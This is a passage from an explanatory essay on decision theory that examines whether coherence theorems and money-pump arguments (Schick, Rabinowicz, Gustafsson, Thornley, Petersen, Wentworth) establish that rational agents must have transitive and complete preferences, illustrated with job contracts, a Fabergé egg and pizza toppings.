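The traveller who stays at home does not look self-defeating, since she buys no tickets and ends up no worse off than she began. But the theorem shows that if she cares at all which town she ends up in, some other policy would do at least as well from every starting point and better from at least one. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* questions whether this already assumes that the agent assigns utilities to outcomes and tries to maximise them. The theorem doesn't assume this about the traveller, since it concerns whether any values would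 fit her policy. None do, but that is a criticism of her only if she ought to have such values.

### Are there any coherence theorems?

Yudkowsky counts results like these among a large family of coherence theorems that all support expected utility. According to the philosopher Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems*, arguments built on these theorems need a proof that any agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to make dominated choices, but none of the theorems provides one.

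Thornley reviews the theorems that other writers cite. The representation theorems aren't about dominated choices, and the Dutch book theorems constrain only credences. Under Cox's theorem, degrees of belief that meet certain conditions must behave like probabilities, but the theorem doesn't involve losses or preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated choices, but Thornley points out that it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

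Some critics objected mainly to the title. They count any result showing that agents who avoid some kind of foolish behaviour are consistent in some way as a coherence theorem, and there are many such results. One critic compared Thornley's claim to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the theorems' assumptions don't hold for every voting system.

Shah replied with a small example. Suppose an agent has a price for every swap of pizza toppings, and no series of swaps that ends where it began costs it money overall. If it would pay to go from mushroom to pineapple, and from pineapple to onion, then it must demand money to go from onion back to mushroom. Otherwise the three swaps would return it to mushroom with less money. This is a theorem about avoiding losses, but as Thornley answered, it only rules out cycles, which is much less than expected utility requires.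 Shah noted that giving the agent a price for every swap already assumes completeness.

Before Thornley's post, John Wentworth complained that too much of the debate was about von Neumann and Morgenstern. He doubted whether their theorem was a coherence theorem at all, because it takes probabilities as given, while Savage's theorem and Wald's complete class theorem derive them. Arbital's list of coherence theorems does begin with Wald's. Wentworth's point is a good answer to critics who have heard only of von Neumann and Morgenstern, but not to Thornley, who discusses all three theorems.

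Wentworth has since conceded much of the point. He thinks Thornley's arguments are wrong in some details, but agrees that the classic theorems derive expected utility from properties that a powerful agent doesn't obviously have. His counterexample is an idealised financial market, which wastes nothing but need not behave like a single expected utility maximiser. He suspects that the real coherence theorem hasn't been discovered yet.

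Thornley replies to the complaint about words that others may define "coherence theorem" however they like. He defends his own definition as the usual one by quoting authors who use the term that way, and under it there are no coherence theorems. Many theorems meet a looser definition, but they don't support the conclusion that agents who avoid dominated choices must be representable as maximising expected utility.

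That part of the dispute is verbal, but the disagreement between Thornley and Shah over a missing condition matters more. Both accept that if an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, the complete class theorem connects failing to maximise expected utility with dominated choices. Shah regards leaving out this condition as a harmless simplification, since a summary in English never lists every assumption of a theorem. Thornley rightly replies that completeness and transitivity are a major part of what the argument was supposed to establish. An author can safely omit a condition that nobody doubts, but it is doubtful whether agents must be able to rank every pair of options.

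Even the claim they agree on needs a further condition. Suppose the cautious stallholder ranks options by their worst result in the table with four columns, breaks ties by the second worst, and so on. Her preferences are complete and transitive, and she never prefers a dominated option to the one that dominates it. Yet she picks the books, which don't have the highest expected utility under any probabilities. Under the complete class theorem, her choice is dominated only if results are averaged over the coin, so a defender also has to show that she should average. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's system, the independence axiom would require this.

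Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing step in a reply to Thornley. He argued that an agent with cyclic preferences will pay pennies to trade round in a circle, and that an agent with a preferential gap between two goods has no reason to refuse a swap in either direction, so a trader can use those swaps to complete a money pump. Agents who avoid such losses would then have complete and transitive preferences, and the complete class theorem would imply that they maximize expected utility.

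Thornley replied that an argument against cycles doesn't apply to someone who prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C, because her preferences violate transitivity without forming a cycle. Thornley also replied that an agent with gaps can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Whether either answer succeeds depends on how an agent should act when it can foresee a series of offers.

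## Can cyclic preferences be exploited?

The job candidate lost $60 to the dean because he treated each offer as if it were the only one. Decision theorists call this myopic choice. He preferred the full professorship to the associate one, the associate to the assistant, and the assistant to the full, so every swap looked like an improvement. But in a fair money pump he would know all the offers beforehand and could see that accepting them all would lose him money.

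### Foresight

The argument needs only one payment, so suppose the first two swaps are free and the last costs $20. One can draw the offers as a decision tree, a diagram that branches wherever the candidate has a choice. Frederic Schick pointed out in 1986 that someone who looks ahead can escape this pump. The candidate can use backward induction, which means predicting his later choices and choosing now in the light of those predictions. He starts with the last offer:

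1. At the third offer he would hold the associate professorship and could pay $20 to get the full one back. He prefers the full professorship even at that price, so he would pay.
2. At the second offer, swapping the assistant professorship for the associate one would therefore leave him with the full professorship less $20. He prefers the assistant professorship to that, so he would refuse.
3. At the first offer, swapping the full professorship for the assistant one would therefore leave him with the assistant professorship. He prefers it to the full one, so he accepts.

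He makes one free swap, stops, and has a contract he prefers to the one he started with.

The first step relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what the agent can still reach. By the third offer, the candidate can no longer have the full professorship for free, so under this principle the fact that he once could is irrelevant to his choice.

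He would still have been exploited if he had planned ahead without predicting his own later choices. Suppose he considers every possible outcome, decides that the associate professorship is acceptable, and makes the first two swaps to get it. He can then either keep it or pay $20 for the full professorship, and he pays. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this naive choice, because he never asked whether he would stick to the plan.

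### A persistent dean

Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) describes a pump that works even on someone who looks ahead. The dean makes the same three offers but repeats any that the candidate refuses, and stops after three rounds. If the candidate refuses the first swap, he can expect to get the assistant professorship in the second round and the associate one in the third. If he accepts it, he can expect to end up with the full professorship less $20, because refusing in the second round would only get him the associate professorship in the third. He prefers the full professorship less $20 to the associate one, so he makes all three swaps and pays the $20.

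A weakness of this argument is that the candidate might expect that if he accepted the first swap, he would become confused and keep the assistant professorship to the end. Refusing would get him the associate professorship, which he prefers, so he refuses and never pays. Accepting would therefore have been a mistake, so he expects confusion only after a mistake. To rule this out, one would have to say that a rational person must trust himself to choose well even after choosing badly.

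### Paying at the first offer

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, solve this problem with the Upfront Money Pump, which uses three different offers. The candidate again starts with the full professorship. The dean first offers to leave him alone for $20. If he refuses, the dean offers to swap his contract for the associate professorship, and if he refuses that too, for the assistant professorship. Accepting any offer ends the sequence.

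| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Full professorship less $20 | Associate professorship, because he would accept the second offer | Accepts |
| Second | Associate professorship | Assistant professorship, because he would accept the third offer | Accepts |
| Third | Assistant professorship | Full professorship | Accepts |

The table is easiest to follow from the bottom up. He would accept the third offer because he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. The second offer is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant professorships, and he would take the associate professorship. So the first offer is a choice between the full professorship less $20 and the associate professorship. He pays the $20, although he could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing all three offers.

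In this tree, the backward-induction choice always ends the sequence, so the candidate never has to trust himself to be rational after a mistake. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that refusing the first offer and refusing the second are both rational. Then he reaches the third offer without having made a mistake, so he is still rational and takes the assistant professorship. But he could have foreseen this at the second offer and taken the associate professorship, which he prefers, so refusing the second offer was irrational. Suppose instead that only refusing the first offer is rational. Then he is still rational at the second offer and takes the associate professorship. But he could have foreseen this at the first offer and taken the full professorship minus $20, which he prefers, so refusing the first offer was also irrational.

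The same method works on longer cycles. The dean first asks for a payment to end the offers, then offers each of the other contracts in turn, from the second-ranked item in the cycle to the last. He can also raise the price. Suppose one cent never changes which of two neighbouring contracts the candidate prefers, however much he has to pay for them. The dean can then prepare about a hundred million offers, each costing a cent less than the one before. The candidate accepts the first and pays just over a million dollars, so the dean never has to make the rest, which would take more than three years at one a second. A real candidate's preferences would change long before the price got that high, but Gustafsson agrees with Schick that any payment for something one could have kept for free is enough for the argument.

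Some philosophers still answer money pumps by appealing to foresight. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, cites work by Sergio Tenenbaum from 2020 and Johann Frick from 2022. He describes both pumps in words of one syllable, so he calls them "wealth pumps".

### What the argument assumes

The Upfront Money Pump works only if the payment is small enough to leave the candidate's preference intact. There may be no such payment for someone who cares only about things that come in whole units, since one unit might be too much. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson suggests charging such a person a small chance of losing a unit. The exploiter then gains only with some probability but still risks no loss.

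The candidate's preferences must also stay the same from one offer to the next. Several critics, including Robert Nozick, have objected that people can change their minds. This is true, but a candidate who escapes exploitation by giving up one of his three preferences has conceded the point, because he no longer has the cyclic preferences that the argument is about.

The series of offers must also be possible. Gustafsson calls this a substantial assumption, since some outcomes can't occur in the order a pump requires. The Upfront Money Pump needs a weaker assumption than the standard pump because the candidate keeps his original contract until he accepts an offer, so the dean never has to undo an outcome that has already happened. The same offers could be made even if a tattoo replaced one of the contracts.

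Tom Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014) avoids backward induction altogether. It describes trades between a customer and an ice cream seller, who might be a kindly old man charging a token fee to get people the ice cream they want. As Gustafsson and Rabinowicz explain it, the customer starts with one unit each of three goods, A, B and C. She can swap A for C, C for B, and B plus a small fee for A. She prefers to make each swap whatever she does about the others. If she makes all three, she again has one unit of each good but has paid the fee.

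This version applies to fewer cases, since nobody can hold three professorships at once. It also requires that her desire for another unit of A doesn't depend on how many she already has, which is doubtful for ice cream. Her earlier choices also must not affect her later ones, which is doubtful if a bad choice can make her less rational afterwards.

### Could he have kept the contract?

The candidate can defend paying the dean. At the first offer, he had no way to secure the full professorship for free, because he could not make his later self refuse the associate one. He chose the best of the options he really had.

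*Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that paying was rational, given the candidate's preferences. Gustafsson criticizes the preferences themselves, which are why the candidate couldn't rely on himself to refuse. In effect, the candidate pays the dean $20 to protect him from his own next choice. A sensible smoker might similarly pay a friend to look after her cigarettes because she expects to crave them more by evening. But the candidate's preferences are the same at every offer, so he doesn't have that excuse for needing protection from himself.

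Brian Hedden defends agents like the candidate by comparing them with the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and both do worse than if they had cooperated. Nobody concludes that either player is irrational, so perhaps an earlier and a later self can also reach a bad result without either being at fault. Gustafsson replies that the dilemma arises only because the two players want different things. The candidate's earlier and later selves have identical preferences, and the later self knows what the earlier one did, so they should be able to coordinate.

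This is a good answer to the objection that the argument locates the irrationality in the wrong choice. It leaves open whether preferences are irrational because they would cost someone money in a situation that may never arise. Gustafsson assumes in his book that they are, but he and Rabinowicz expressly set the question aside in their earlier paper.

### Looking at every outcome

The proof that the candidate must pay assumes that when he predicts one result from accepting and another from refusing, he should choose the option whose result he prefers. The manuscript *Rational choice* rejects this assumption. It describes someone who will accept a little pain for a little money, but not a lot of pain for a lot of money. She prefers $2 and one unit of pain to nothing, and $4 and two units to $2 and one unit, but she prefers nothing to $4 and two units. These preferences form a cycle, although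 none of them looks foolish on its own.

According to *Rational choice*, a person with cyclic preferences is rational if no series of choices can lead her to an outcome that she would have rejected in a direct choice from everything available at the start. Each option in a cycle is worse than some other option, so she can't simply choose the best and needs another rule for choosing from the whole set. One such rule allows an option unless she prefers some other option both to it and to everything she prefers it to. In the Upfront Money Pump, this rule allows the candidate to take any of the three contracts for free, but forbids the full professorship less $20, because the full professorship at no charge meets both conditions for ruling it out.

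He can therefore refuse the dean's first offer. He will end up with the associate or the assistant professorship, both of which he finds acceptable, without paying anything. The philosopher Arif Ahmed calls this kind of policy self-regulation.

Gustafsson replies that the proof by contradiction still shows that the candidate's refusal is irrational, since he prefers the full professorship less $20 to what he expects to get. This reply is weak because the original complaint was that cyclic preferences make people pay for what they already have, and this candidate doesn't pay. The only complaint left is that he ignored a comparison between two options, and the two sides already disagree about whether that comparison should settle the matter.

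Gustafsson has a stronger reply that adds chance. Suppose the candidate will receive one of the three contracts, each with equal chance. Before the draw, the dean offers to make the result final for $20. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer him a swap after the draw, for $40, to the contract he prefers to the one he drew: from full to assistant, from associate to full, or from assistant to associate. Suppose his preferences are strong enough that he would still want each swap at that price. Only two options remain after the draw, so considering every available option no longer protects him, and he accepts the swap.

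Refusing the first offer therefore gets him a random contract minus $40. Each contract still has a one-third chance, because the swaps only change which draw leads to which job. Paying at the start gets him a random contract minus $20, so he pays, although he could have had a random contract for free by refusing both offers. Self-regulation requires him to avoid results he would not have chosen at the outset, but here he expects such a result whatever he does. This version also depends on his preferring a random contract minus $20 to a random contract minus $40, which he could hardly deny. The argument is the best reason to think that defenders of cyclic preferences can't escape exploitation just by considering all the outcomes.

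### Other defences

A more radical defence is to reject decision-tree separability. The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects it because succeeding in some decision problems requires caring about branches of the tree that one can no longer reach. Suppose a driver will rescue a stranded hiker only if he can tell that she will pay him when they get to town. Once she is in town, paying gains her nothing, but if she were someone who wouldn't pay, she would still be stranded. This example depends on the driver's ability to predict her. The dean makes the same offers whatever he expects the candidate to do, so the hiker's reason for paying doesn't carry over to the candidate. Sticking to a plan of refusing every offer is a form of resolute choice, and the candidate would need some other reason to do it.

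Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental Rationality Revamped*, accepts that rational preferences can be cyclic and that acting on them can be self-defeating. She argues that rationality therefore sometimes requires restraint. To explain where restraint comes from, she distinguishes responses that compare options from responses that put an option in a category, such as "terrible". Someone with cyclic preferences can still see that the result of following them would be terrible, and stop. This does little to help the candidate with the dean, since being $20 poorer is hardly terrible.

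In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Baumann (2022) argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases, because the importance of a difference between options need not grow in proportion to its size. The example of the person trading pain for money shows how this could produce a cycle. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has defended "quasi-cyclical" preferences, in which someone ranks an outcome differently under two descriptions while knowing that both describe the same outcome. In *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, Dohrn (2025) doubts both that people have such preferences and that having them could be rational.

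Cyclic preferences can also cause trouble where no money pump is possible. Sandmann (2023), in *Irrationality and Indecision*, gives the example of Sophie, a student who prefers physics to philosophy, philosophy to political science, and political science to physics. She will choose her subject only once, so nobody can lead her through a cycle of trades. But she can't justify her choice to herself, because whichever subject she picks, she prefers another. Sandmann sees this as indecision, which she might overcome by finding out that she can study quantum theory in the philosophy department. Gustafsson suggests that Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes may have had a similar point in mind in 1955, and meant only that their candidate would regret whichever contract he chose.

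### From cycles to transitivity

Forbidding cycles is a weaker requirement than transitivity. In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) notes that the classic pump applies only to cycles of strict preference, not to other violations of transitivity. An example about sugar in coffee shows the difference.

Suppose a woman can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. If she starts with one lump, she will pay to keep it in the Upfront Money Pump, as the candidate paid for his contract.

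Gustafsson points out that she can tell one lump from two indirectly, by comparing each with three, since one tastes different from three but two doesn't. But if she cares only about how the cup in front of her tastes and how much sugar is in it, this gives her no reason to change her preferences.

Now suppose she doesn't mind how much sugar she eats. She is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but still prefers three to one. This violates transitivity but isn't a cycle, because only one of the preferences is strict. Adding a few pennies to the options can turn it into a cycle, if any amount of money, however small, breaks an indifference. She then prefers two lumps and a penny to three lumps, and one lump and two pennies to two lumps and a penny. If the sweeter taste is worth more than two pennies to her, she also prefers three lumps to one lump and two pennies.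 All three preferences are now strict, so the pump works on her again. Mongin describes another method, which Gustafsson proposed in 2010. It replaces the three options with three lotteries and applies a dominance principle to them.

Gustafsson's argument for transitivity depends on completeness. If the woman had preferential gaps instead of indifferences, a few pennies might not turn either gap into a preference, in which case there would be no cycle to exploit.

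## Must an agent be able to rank every pair of options?

The money pump for transitivity failed against a coffee drinker with preferential gaps, so that argument depends on completeness, the axiom that rules gaps out. The complete class theorem and the pumps for independence and continuity in *Money-Pump Arguments* also depend on it. Yet completeness is the least plausible of the axioms at first sight. Someone who can't rank two careers may only have recognized that the question is hard, which is not an obvious mistake in the way that circular preferences are.

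### Telling a gap from indifference

Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose Iris prefers neither to the other. To find out whether she is indifferent or has a gap, we can improve one option slightly, say by adding a dollar to the egg. If she is indifferent, she will now prefer the egg, just as she would prefer one of two pots of ten $1 bills if we added an eleventh bill to it. If she still has no preference, she has a gap. Philosophers call this the small-improvement test, and it works just as well with a small loss.

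The test rests on the idea that indifference makes two options exactly equal, so whatever is better than one is better than the other. This presupposes some transitivity, so the test would wrongly attribute a gap to the coffee drinker who was indifferent between neighbouring amounts of sugar but preferred three lumps to one. Gustafsson avoids the problem by stipulating that a lack of preference is a gap only if it persists when one option is made slightly worse in some way. His reason is that gaps and indifference would otherwise not differ in practice.

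An observer can run the test with trades. Suppose Iris has, at different times, swapped the egg for the album and the album for the egg, which suggests that she prefers neither. If she now refuses to swap the album for the egg and a dollar, she has a gap in her preferences. If she accepts, she may still have a gap, because she might have refused the egg and a penny.

Completeness needs a defence even though Iris has to take something, because we can't tell from her choice how she compared the options. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, even though it doesn't prefer the hay to the water.

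Revealed preference theory can't provide evidence for completeness either. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that the theory already assumes completeness, so it leaves no room for gaps in an agent's preferences.

Another objection to the axiom is that nobody has opinions about every pair of options. Gustafsson answers that a preference is a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. Similarly, a calculator can work out the sum of any two numbers without storing every sum in advance. This answer covers the many pairs that Iris has never thought about, but not the egg and the album, which she has compared at length without reaching a ranking.

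### A pump that forces nothing

Iris prefers the egg (A) to the egg less a dollar (A−), and has a gap between each of these and the album (B). She owns the egg, and a dealer who has the album tells her beforehand about two offers. He will offer her the album for her egg, and if she accepts, he will then offer to give the egg back for the album and a dollar.

She may accept the first offer because she doesn't prefer A to B, and the second because she doesn't prefer B to A−. If she accepts both, she has paid a dollar for an egg she could have kept for free. Thornley traces this pump to the philosopher Ruth Chang, who suggested it in 1997.

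The job candidate's preferences forced him to pay the dean, but nothing forces Iris. She can refuse either offer without acting against any of her preferences, and she then keeps her dollar. An exploiter also runs a risk, because she may stop after one swap and leave him with A in place of B. (Few dealers would mind if the A was a Fabergé egg.)

Gustafsson argues that Iris is irrational all the same. His argument has five steps:

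1. Accepting both offers is irrational, because she would knowingly pay for something she could have kept for free.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's preferences and credences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational. Otherwise she would break a requirement of rationality without breaking one at any particular moment.
3. Accepting the second offer isn't irrational. She can now have only B or A−, and she prefers neither. This step relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that only what she can still reach bears on her choice.
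4. So if she accepts both offers, accepting the first was irrational.
5. Whether a choice is rational may depend on what the agent expects to do later, but not on what she in fact does later. So accepting the first offer is irrational even if she then keeps the album.

He generalises this into a rule of precaution. An agent should not give up an option if she would then face a choice between a souring of it and something she doesn't prefer to it. The rule protects Iris from the dealer's two offers, since she keeps the egg. But the dealer can use the rule itself to get a dollar out of her. He announces four offers, and accepting any of them ends the sequence:

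| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What she should do by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Egg less $1 | Egg less $2, or the album | Accept |
| Second | Egg less $2 | Album | Either |
| Third | Album | Album less $1, or the egg | Accept |
| Fourth | Album less $1 | Egg | Either |

At the fourth offer she has a gap, so she might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the album less $1 when she could have had the album, and could not get her anything she likes better than the album, so by the rule she accepts the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, where she again has a gap. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her with the egg less $2. By the rule she pays $1 to avoid this, although she could have kept the egg for free by refusing every offer.

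The money pump works only if the agent still cannot rank the two options after either one is made slightly worse. Gustafsson assumes that if the options are so hard to compare that making one slightly worse leaves them unranked, then making the other slightly worse does too.

The argument depends mostly on its fifth step, which implies that a woman is irrational if she gives up the egg for the album, even if she keeps the album for the rest of her life and never pays anyone. Gustafsson considers someone who is certain that she would keep the album because she always breaks ties in a particular way. He replies that his argument makes no assumption about what she expects, so her certainty doesn't weaken it. He accepts that the argument would fail if it were irrational for her to depart from her usual way of breaking ties at the second offer, but that claim requires rejecting decision-tree separability.

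### Never taking less than you turned down

Thornley's policy of never choosing an option strictly worse than one already turned down protects Iris from the dealer. If she gives up the egg for the album, she won't accept the egg less $1. She doesn't lose money on the four offers either. She refuses to pay $1, and once she has turned down the egg less $1, she can't take the egg less $2. She may then take the album. If she refuses it, she can't take the album less $1, so she keeps the egg.

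A policy that saved her money by making her act against her own preferences would be a poor defence of those preferences. Thornley proves that this one never does so, given three assumptions. Her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance what offers will come, and she can use backward induction. Suppose she has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. For the policy to conflict with her preferences, it would have to forbid Y, because she prefers X to Y, and make her take Z although she prefers Y to Z. The proof shows that this can't happen:

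1. She prefers X to Y and Y to Z, so by transitivity she prefers X to Z.
2. Both Y and Z are therefore worse than X.
3. When she turned down X, she could foresee the choice between Y and Z. With backward induction, she would not have given up X for two options that were both worse. This contradicts the supposition that she turned it down.

The result also holds for longer series of offers. By transitivity, anything worse than a forbidden option is also forbidden, so the policy can conflict with her preferences only when it forbids every available option. If she knows all the possible outcomes from the start, and there are finitely many, at least one is not worse than any other. She can aim for that one and always have a permitted option.

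Without foresight, Iris might run out of options that are no worse than one she turned down. Suppose she swaps the egg for the album, a thief takes the album, and the dealer then offers her the egg for $1 or for $2. Buying it back at either price is worse than keeping it would have been, and so is going home with nothing. Thornley thinks her loss in such cases reflects what she didn't know and need not count against her preferences.

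The policy makes Iris's choices depend on the past. Suppose her neighbour has the same preferences and options but has always owned her own album. The policy allows the neighbour to swap her album for the egg less a dollar, but not Iris, because she once had the egg. For Gustafsson, the egg that Iris gave up is a sunk cost by the time of the second offer. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* observes that all the agents he considers, including those who look ahead, are assumed to treat such history as irrelevant.

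Sunk costs are a bad reason to do what one would otherwise prefer not to do, such as sitting through a dull film because one has paid for the ticket. Iris doesn't act against her preferences in this way, because she doesn't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album. Her preferences leave the choice open, so something else has to settle it. Her memory of the egg is a better guide than a coin toss, which would cost her a dollar half the time. Her policy is therefore less demanding than resolute choice, which can require an agent to act against her present preferences to stick to a plan.

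Iris could even accept decision-tree separability. She would then say that taking the egg less a dollar is rationally permitted at the second offer, but not take it. Gustafsson's fifth step would still imply that she was irrational to accept the first offer. But cyclic preferences looked foolish because they made the job candidate pay for what he already had, and Iris pays nothing unless she adopts the rule of precaution. The argument may show that she breaks a requirement of rationality, but it doesn't show that she will defeat her own aims.

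### Several utility functions

Preferences with gaps can also be represented by utility functions. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann dropped completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. He showed that a single utility function can still give the preferred lottery a higher expected utility whenever the agent has a preference, although the function also ranks pairs that the agent doesn't. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok gave a fuller representation that uses a set of utility functions. The agent finds lottery X at least as good as lottery Y exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as high an expected utility as Y, so the agent has a gap when some functions rank X higher and others rank Y higher.

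For Iris, two functions are enough. One scores each option as a treasure and the other as a keepsake. (A dollar is worth a whole point here to keep the arithmetic simple.)

| | As a treasure | As a keepsake |
|---|---|---|
| Egg (A) | 5 | 2 |
| Egg less a dollar (A−) | 4 | 1 |
| Album (B) | 1 | 5 |

The egg scores higher than the egg less a dollar on both measures, so she prefers it. The album scores lower than either on the first measure and higher on the second, so she can't rank it against them. Adding a dollar to the egg raises its scores to 6 and 3, but the 3 is still below the album's 5 as a keepsake. Adding four dollars instead would raise them to 9 and 6, both higher than the album's, so she would prefer the egg with the money.

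One could turn Iris's preferences into a complete ranking by taking a weighted average of the two scores. If the treasure score has weight w, the egg gets 2 + 3w and the album gets 5 − 4w. The egg ranks higher if w is above 3/7, and the album does if w is below that. Her preferences don't determine a weight, but completeness in effect requires her to have one.

The set of functions also ranks lotteries, and it can rank a lottery above an option even when it ranks none of the lottery's outcomes above that option. Suppose she can also have a painting that scores 2.5 on both functions. Neither the egg nor the album beats it on both, but a coin toss between them does, averaging 3 on one and 3.5 on the other. The stallholder's books lost to a coin toss between umbrellas and sunglasses in the same way. If she can toss the coin, she should do that rather than take the painting.

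These preferences obey transitivity and independence, so Iris gives up much less than someone who abandons the whole theory. Statisticians and economists have extended the approach to cases where the probabilities are not given. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, showed that without completeness a standard set of axioms yields a convex set of expected utilities, so any average of two members is also a member. The utilities may vary with the state of the world, as the value of dry socks does in a storm, but at least one member must combine ordinary probabilities with utilities that stay the same in every state. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, developed measures of how incomplete an agent's preferences are, including separate ones for gaps that come from beliefs and gaps that come from tastes.

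### Would the gaps disappear in practice?

Someone who follows Thornley's policy may look more and more like an agent with a complete ranking. Once Iris has taken the album, she refuses the egg minus a dollar every time, just as she would if she preferred the album. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell go further and argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to fill them deliberately. Wentworth had earlier written that an agent who won't swap two pizza toppings in either direction need not be making a dominated choice, but he changed his mind.

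Their agent consists of two people, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it only if both agree:

| | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Together, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but have a gap between anchovy and each of the others. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, they have mushroom and someone offers to swap it for anchovy, which John vetoes. In the other, they have anchovy and someone offers to swap it for pepperoni, which David vetoes. They therefore have an equal chance of ending up with mushroom or anchovy. If they agree beforehand to accept both offers, they have an equal chance of anchovy or pepperoni instead. David's expected utility rises from 2 to 2.5 and John's from 1.5 to 2.

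If the pepperoni offer were much more likely than the anchovy offer, this agreement would leave David worse off. He and John could then use a random draw to decide whether he gives up his veto, with the chances set so that they get anchovy as often as before. The only change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps of this type have an incentive to commit to a complete ranking. They present the argument as a sketch and mention several difficulties. For example, John and David ignore later offers when they trade, but think ahead when they make the agreement. John and David must also share the same beliefs about which offers are coming.

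It is less clear that refusing both offers is a dominated choice. In each state, the agreement replaces mushroom with anchovy or anchovy with pepperoni, and they have a gap between the two toppings in both cases. The agreement is better only if one compares the overall chances of each topping. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, a 2025 paper, addresses this kind of conflict. By one principle, a gamble is better than another if it gives you the same chances, but of outcomes you prefer. By another, you need not disprefer a gamble that is guaranteed not to bring you an outcome you disprefer. The paper defends the first principle against the second, and anyone who represents gaps by a set of expected utility functions has to agree, because both David's function and John's favour the agreement.

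Even so, the example doesn't show that an agent must give up its gaps. John and David lose out because they refuse every swap across a gap. Petersen proposes a rule for agents who choose between whole plans. The agent sets aside any plan that is worse than another available plan, then picks any remaining plan that no other remaining plan dominated earlier. He proves that an agent who combines this rule with backward induction will avoid sure losses and won't pass up sure gains, even under uncertainty. His proof assumes something weaker than transitivity, namely that no cycle of "at least as preferred as" contains a strict preference.

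Petersen uses "trammelling" for the worry that an agent with incomplete preferences will end up acting on a complete ranking. When the agent knows all its options in advance, he thinks the worry comes from confusing what the agent chose with what it had to choose. The mule walks steadily towards the hay, but it could equally have set off towards the water. Wentworth replied that this only moves the trammelling to the start, when the agent picks one plan. From then on, he argued, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan.

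Wentworth seems right about a single run of choices. If no plan or mixture of plans is better according to every one of the agent's utility functions, then the agent's plan maximises some weighted average of those functions, for the same geometrical reason as in the complete class theorem. Iris's choice of the album fits any weight on treasure below 3/7. But her preferences would also have allowed her to keep the egg, which fits only weights of 3/7 or more. Over several separate runs she might do both, and a dollar more or less would not settle which she chose. No single utility function describes that pattern. Whether to say that her preferences have become complete depends on whether the question is about what she will do next or how she ranks the options.

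Unexpected options can narrow her choices further. If Iris gave up the egg for the album and only later learned that she could have the egg less a dollar, she would have to keep the album to avoid ending up with less than she turned down. Petersen proves that such effects are limited. If the new choices involve no new outcomes, her choices stay as open as before. If they do, she can still choose freely between options that she can't rank against each other, provided that no other outcome is better than any of them. He also gives a lower limit on how many options stay open when outcomes can be sorted into classes, so that she can compare any two in the same class and none in different classes. That result doesn't apply to Iris, whose outcomes can't be sorted this way. She can compare the egg plus four dollars with both the egg and the album, but she can't compare the egg with the album.

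### The other axioms without completeness

If rational agents may have gaps in their preferences, the money pump for cyclic preferences still works, because it uses only strict preferences. The arguments for the other three axioms are harder to defend. For example, a diner violates transitivity if she prefers onion pizza to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom but has a gap between onion and mushroom.

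A seller might offer her onion or mushroom, and tell her that if she takes mushroom, she can then pay a penny to swap it for pineapple and another to swap that for onion. If she thinks ahead, she sees that taking mushroom would leave her with onion and two pennies poorer, so she takes the onion at once, and would do so even if it cost a penny. Yet if both slices were free and no more offers followed, she might well take the mushroom. In effect, she pays to avoid offers she could have ignored. Thornley is inclined to call this irrational, but he points out that it isn't a dominated choice, since she never ends up with something worse than another outcome she could have had.

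His policy can't help this diner. If she had mushroom and turned down a free swap for onion, the policy would forbid her to take pineapple less a penny, because she likes it less than onion. She would be left with mushroom, which she likes even less. Thornley's proof excludes her because it assumes that strict preferences are transitive, and Gustafsson's pump can't establish that assumption for agents with gaps. A defender of gaps therefore needs some other reason to accept transitivity.

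Some philosophers would describe preferences in the hard cases as indeterminate rather than incomplete. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* considers someone who compares a career as a clarinettist with a career in law, and doesn't want to judge either at least as preferred as the other. Her preferences may have a gap, or they may be indeterminate, so that there is no fact about which of several rankings is hers. The paper argues that the difference is crucial for the money-pump argument for transitivity. It may matter because an argument that assumes completeness can be applied to each candidate ranking in turn, if each is complete, but not to preferences with a real gap.

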